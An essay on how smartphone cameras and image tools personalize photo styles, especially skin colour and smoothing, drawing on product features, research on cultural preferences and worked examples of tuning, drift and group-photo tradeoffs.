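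The iPhone 18 Pro adds controls for texture, grain and glow, and an option to soften skin. In *I tested the iPhone 18 Pro’s and Pixel 11 Pro’s photo styles*, Bhutani (2026) writes that the soft-skin option works like a beauty filter, though he thinks it can look good when toned down. In 2018 Apple blamed a bug for smoothing people's selfies, but it now offers smoothing as a feature that the owner has to choose.

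Google's version, Camera Looks, arrived with the Pixel 11 in August 2026. Owners can keep the standard processing, called Original, or replace it with Natural, Shadows, Vanilla (which adds a golden glow) or one of six more stylized Looks. According to Zack in *7 can't-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch*, Google created the Looks by merging fewer frames or rewriting the tables that convert recorded colours into finished ones. Real Tone stays on underneath because, Bhutani explains, a preset that makes a landscape dramatic can also turn skin an unnatural colour.

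### Asking before the first picture

An active choice makes the user pick a setting before starting, so no default applies. The Pixel 11 comes close. When owners first open the camera, it walks them through the Looks and lets them choose one (Bhatia, 2026, *Google is hiding a helpful Camera Looks shortcut on the Pixel 11*).

Xiaomi phones with Leica-branded cameras offer a simpler choice between two modes, Leica Authentic and Leica Vibrant. The companies describe Authentic differently. Xiaomi's *How to change the Leica photographic styles when shooting* calls its colours natural and true to life. The manual for a phone sold by Leica itself says Authentic has "the characteristic look of a Leica camera" and Vibrant has a "smartphone-style look". Marius Eschweiler, who runs Leica's mobile business, told Fast Company Middle East that Authentic is meant to be closer to the real scene. He recalled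 "a very tough discussion" about this with Xiaomi's engineers.

Owners may have only the names to go on when they choose. "Authentic" sounds like the honest option and "Original" sounds unprocessed, although Original is Google's ordinary heavy processing. Owners would learn more from seeing each option applied to photos of themselves. This may be why Apple's *Use latest generation Photographic Styles* says owners must take at least four photos before they can choose a default. But owners only reach that choice by opening the camera's settings.

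An active choice also happens once, before the owner has used the camera. Bhatia called Camera Looks one of the phone's best features, yet barely used it until he found a hidden shortcut that put the Looks on the main screen. Even with the shortcut, users can't switch between Original, Natural, Shadows and Vanilla. Roepel notes that Samsung's Camera Assistant app, which can soften over-sharpened pictures, may not come installed. If reviewers who like these features seldom open the menu, most owners probably never will. The default still determines how their pictures look, so a company can't justify a bad default by pointing to the alternatives.

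### Learning from ratings and edits

Software could avoid the menu by working out what each person likes. *RefRetouch*, by Weldengus, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a recent method developed partly at the phone maker vivo's imaging lab. It works in four steps:

1. A network compares each of the user's photos before and after editing, and condenses the difference into a list of 2,048 numbers.
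2. For a new photo, the software finds the user's most similar earlier photos, normally three.
3. It blends their lists, giving closer matches more weight. If the similarity scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%.
4. A second, smaller network uses the blend to convert every pixel's colour into a new one.

The team tested how closely the results matched a retoucher's real edits. It reports quality in decibels (PSNR), which convert into a typical error in brightness levels:

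error = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

The conversion is approximate because the published figures are averages over many pictures.

| Example edits | Pictures | Typical error, out of 255 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Related portraits, edited alike | 19.1 |
| 3 | Related portraits, edited alike | 16.2 |
| 6 | Related portraits, edited alike | 13.9 |
| 20 | Mixed photographs | 18.2 |
| 50 | Mixed photographs | 17.7 |
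| 100 | Mixed photographs | 17.4 |

A few examples help a lot when the photographs are alike. When the photographs are mixed, going from 20 examples to 100 reduces the error by less than 5%.

When the software blended all 100 examples instead of the three closest, the error rose to 20.4, higher than when it blended the three closest from a set of only 20. One person's taste apparently can't be reduced to one average style. *Personalized Image Enhancement Featuring Masked Style Modeling* (2023), whose method learns from a few dozen preferred pictures, criticizes earlier systems for giving each user one style for everything. Any style that an owner sets once and forgets has the same problem. Bhatia, for example, wants deep shadows in some landscapes and natural colours elsewhere.

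RefRetouch applies one colour conversion to the whole picture, so it can't learn to lighten its user's skin and leave a friend's unchanged. If a wooden door is the same colour as somebody's cheek, both change.

Midjourney, an AI image generator, has used learned taste on a larger scale. If a user has no personal profile, it fills in whatever the prompt leaves open with the combined preferences and biases of its community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Users build a profile by choosing between pairs of pictures. The first version needed at least 200 ratings. Midjourney later reduced the minimum to 40, according to its *Profiles and Moodboards*, which says a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings but still improves with 2,000. At three seconds each, 40 ratings take two minutes and 2,000 take an hour and forty minutes.

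Forty ratings don't say much about any one feature. Suppose that someone picks the smoother face in 60% of 40 pairs. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.077

or almost 8 percentage points, so a person with no preference could easily produce the same result. With 200 ratings the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and the preference becomes fairly clear. But this assumes that every pair tests smoothness, while real pairs differ in many ways at once.

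According to Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*, Midjourney released its first model with personalization on by default in April 2025. Since August 2026 users have also been able to apply their profiles when editing existing pictures, according to Powerdrill, a software company. A profile built from someone's ratings of imaginary people can therefore now change how a real person looks in a photograph.

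### Tuning by region or skin tone

Regional tuning needs no effort from the owner. In the simplest version, the company gives the software a different preferred skin colour for each market. Zeng and Luo ran their experiments for this purpose, and Tecno, a brand with a large market in Africa, has advertised cameras tuned for darker skin. Companies seldom publish the colours they aim for, so outsiders can't tell how common or how strong this tuning is.

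The camera can instead choose the target from the skin it detects, which seems fairer to people who don't match their country's majority. But it creates a new problem at the borders between categories. Suppose that the software moves brown skin 30% of the way towards a lightness of 46 and tan skin 30% of the way towards 56, with the border at 53.2. Someone at 53 ends up at

53 + 0.3 × (46 − 53) = 50.9

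and someone at 53.5 ends up at

53.5 + 0.3 × (56 − 53.5) = 54.25

The two people began half a unit apart, a difference nobody could see, and are now more than three units apart, which is enough to notice. The software has made people within each category more alike and pushed the categories apart, roughly as a stereotype does. The same person could also move into the other category by turning towards a window.

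### How much do tastes differ?

In *Cultural differences in preferences for facial coloration* (2018), Han, Wang and colleagues showed 101 White British and 95 Chinese participants pairs of pictures of the same face. The two versions differed by six units in yellowness, lightness or redness, and participants clicked on the more attractive one. To give a sense of scale, the table converts the published regression coefficients into how often a typical participant would choose each version.

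| Version chosen | White British participants | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Yellower | 61% | 27% |
| Lighter | 58% | 86% |
| Redder | 87% | 79% |

The groups disagreed about yellowness, but neither was close to unanimous. If a company had equal numbers of customers from each group and used one of the two yellowness settings for everyone, the better one would match about 56% of these preferences. A separate setting for each group would match 67%, so regional tuning would help, but a third of the preferences would still not be matched. Regional tuning would not help with lightness, because both groups tended to prefer the lighter version.

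The Chinese participants had lived in Britain for about a year on average, so a phone tuned for the country where it was sold would have given them the British setting. For yellowness and lightness, the viewer's background affected preferences in much the same way whether the face was Chinese or White. A camera that adapts to the skin it detects would not account for these differences, because they depend on who is looking at the picture.

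Yuan, Ou and Luo found a similar split between British and African observers in *Effects of Skin Tone and Facial Characteristics on Perceived Attractiveness*. Both groups liked strongly coloured skin, but British observers preferred a hue angle close to 41°, and African observers preferred redder faces. The groups disagreed most about skin near a* = 18 and b* = 16, which has a hue angle of arctan(16/18), or about 42°, almost the same as the British preference. A camera tuned to please British observers could therefore produce skin colours close to those the two groups disagree about most.

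All of this may overstate how much skin colour matters. Lu, Yang and colleagues found that Chinese and western European observers use colour differently when they judge attractiveness, but that both groups rely on it less than earlier research suggested. They also found no evidence that redder skin looks more attractive, which conflicts with Han and colleagues' result.

*Do All Asians Look the Same?*, by You, Park and colleagues (2023), looks at what people post rather than what they choose in a laboratory. They collected about 18,000 Instagram selfies using hashtags meant to represent South Korea, Hong Kong, Japan and Thailand, and found differences in skin tone, texture and brightness. They argue convincingly against treating East Asian taste as uniform, but the data is rough. The "Thai" hashtag, "cantik", is a Malay and Indonesian word, and the skin-tone analysis left out colours below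 a certain lightness.

Selfies also reflect the camera that took them. You et al. acknowledge that phones alter faces by default. A company that used selfies to learn which skin colour people in a country prefer could therefore measure its own earlier settings instead.

### One camera, several faces

McCormack told PetaPixel that Photographic Styles allow people "to be seen the way they choose to be seen". He then said that they were about "giving choice back to the photographer". In most portraits other than selfies, the photographer and the subject are different people, and only the photographer gets the choice.

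Suppose three people pose for a group picture on one of their phones. The phone's owner wants to look 5 units lighter than in an unaltered picture. A cousin, proud of a tan, wants to look 2 units darker. A friend wants no change. The table shows how far each person would be from the look they want under each possible rule.

| What the camera does | Owner | Cousin | Friend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
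| Applies the owner's style to everyone | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Applies the average wish (1 unit lighter) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Leaves everyone's skin alone | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Gives each person their own style | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner's style has the worst total and gives both guests a result noticeably different from what they wanted. Leaving everyone's appearance unchanged noticeably disappoints only the owner, who can still edit the picture afterwards. These wishes are invented. If all three people wanted to look lighter, the owner's style would do better, but the owner's phone can't detect what the guests want.

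The last row looks ideal, and iPhones already do part of it by adjusting up to four people in a group individually. To do the rest, the phone would have to recognize each guest and look up what they like, which means either storing face data about people who never agreed to it or having their own phones send their preferences. A stored preference could also be wrong for the occasion, since Apple found that tastes vary with mood and situation.

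Separate styles would also change how people look next to each other. They would widen the gap between an owner who starts at a lightness of 62 and a cousin who starts at 52 from 10 units to 17. Each may like their own face, but anyone who was there when the picture was taken might find it odd.

### When software learns a wish for lighter skin

A learned default can also change the taste it learns from. Suppose that someone wants to look d units lighter than their real skin. As they get used to the lightened pictures, a share g of whatever the camera adds starts to seem normal, and they want d on top of that. If the software keeps following their choices, the lightening settles at

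d / (1 − g)

When d is 3, someone who never gets used to the change stays 3 units lighter. If half of the change comes to seem normal, the lightening settles at 6 units, and if 80% does, it settles at 15. In the 80% case, a person with brown skin at a lightness of 45 would appear at 60, which is two categories lighter, at intermediate, on the typology angle scale. No published experiment seems to have measured g for skin, so the drift could be large or close to zero.

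The choices the software offers also matter. Han and colleagues compared a lighter version with a darker one, which shows which direction people prefer but not how far they would go. A system that learned only from such pairs could keep lightening a face as long as people chose the lighter version. Including the unaltered face in each comparison would let people stop this.

### Is it the company's business?

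An obvious reply is that adults may decide how they look in their own pictures. A company that refuses to offer skin lightening imposes its taste on customers, much as it would by lightening everyone's skin.

The history of skin lightening partly supports this reply. You and colleagues describe a dispute among fans of Korean pop music. Korean fans edited pictures of singers to make their skin bright and flawless. Some international fans called this whitewashing and recoloured the pictures to restore "natural" skin, but others, including Koreans, objected that the new versions were tinted yellow. Outsiders who try to correct a beauty standard can easily introduce their own. But a local standard isn't necessarily harmless. According to research that You and colleagues cite, pale skin in Japan has helped mark people as Japanese, while tanned skin has been associated with Okinawan and Korean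 minorities.

Respect for choice is a good reason to let people lighten or smooth their own faces, as long as the control works in both directions and starts at zero. It doesn't justify doing the same to somebody else. A photographer can answer that portraits have always involved interpretation and that friends can ask for another version, but friends can only ask if they see the picture and realize that the phone has a style switched on. Sarah Silver, a fashion photographer who worked with Photographic Styles, said that her models appear as they want to be seen, but her models know they are being photographed and can tell her what they want.

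Personalization best suits changes that leave people's features alone. Grain, contrast, the depth of shadows in a landscape and the strength of sharpening on buildings are matters of taste, and a wrong guess only means the owner likes the picture slightly less. The rendering of the owner's skin could also be personalized, if the camera can limit the change to the owner's face. This seems feasible because many phones already store a model of their owner's face for unlocking the screen.

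A personal default doesn't suit other people's skin colour, skin texture and face shape, or photographs that serve as records. A patient who chose Apple's Amber style two years ago may have forgotten about it when they send a doctor a picture of possible jaundice. Apple's styles are reversible, so the phone could send the standard version instead, but it would need something to prompt it.

Basic quality shouldn't depend on a personal setting. A dark-skinned person should not have to find a style called Bright to avoid looking like a silhouette, and choosing it on their own phone wouldn't help when somebody else takes the picture.
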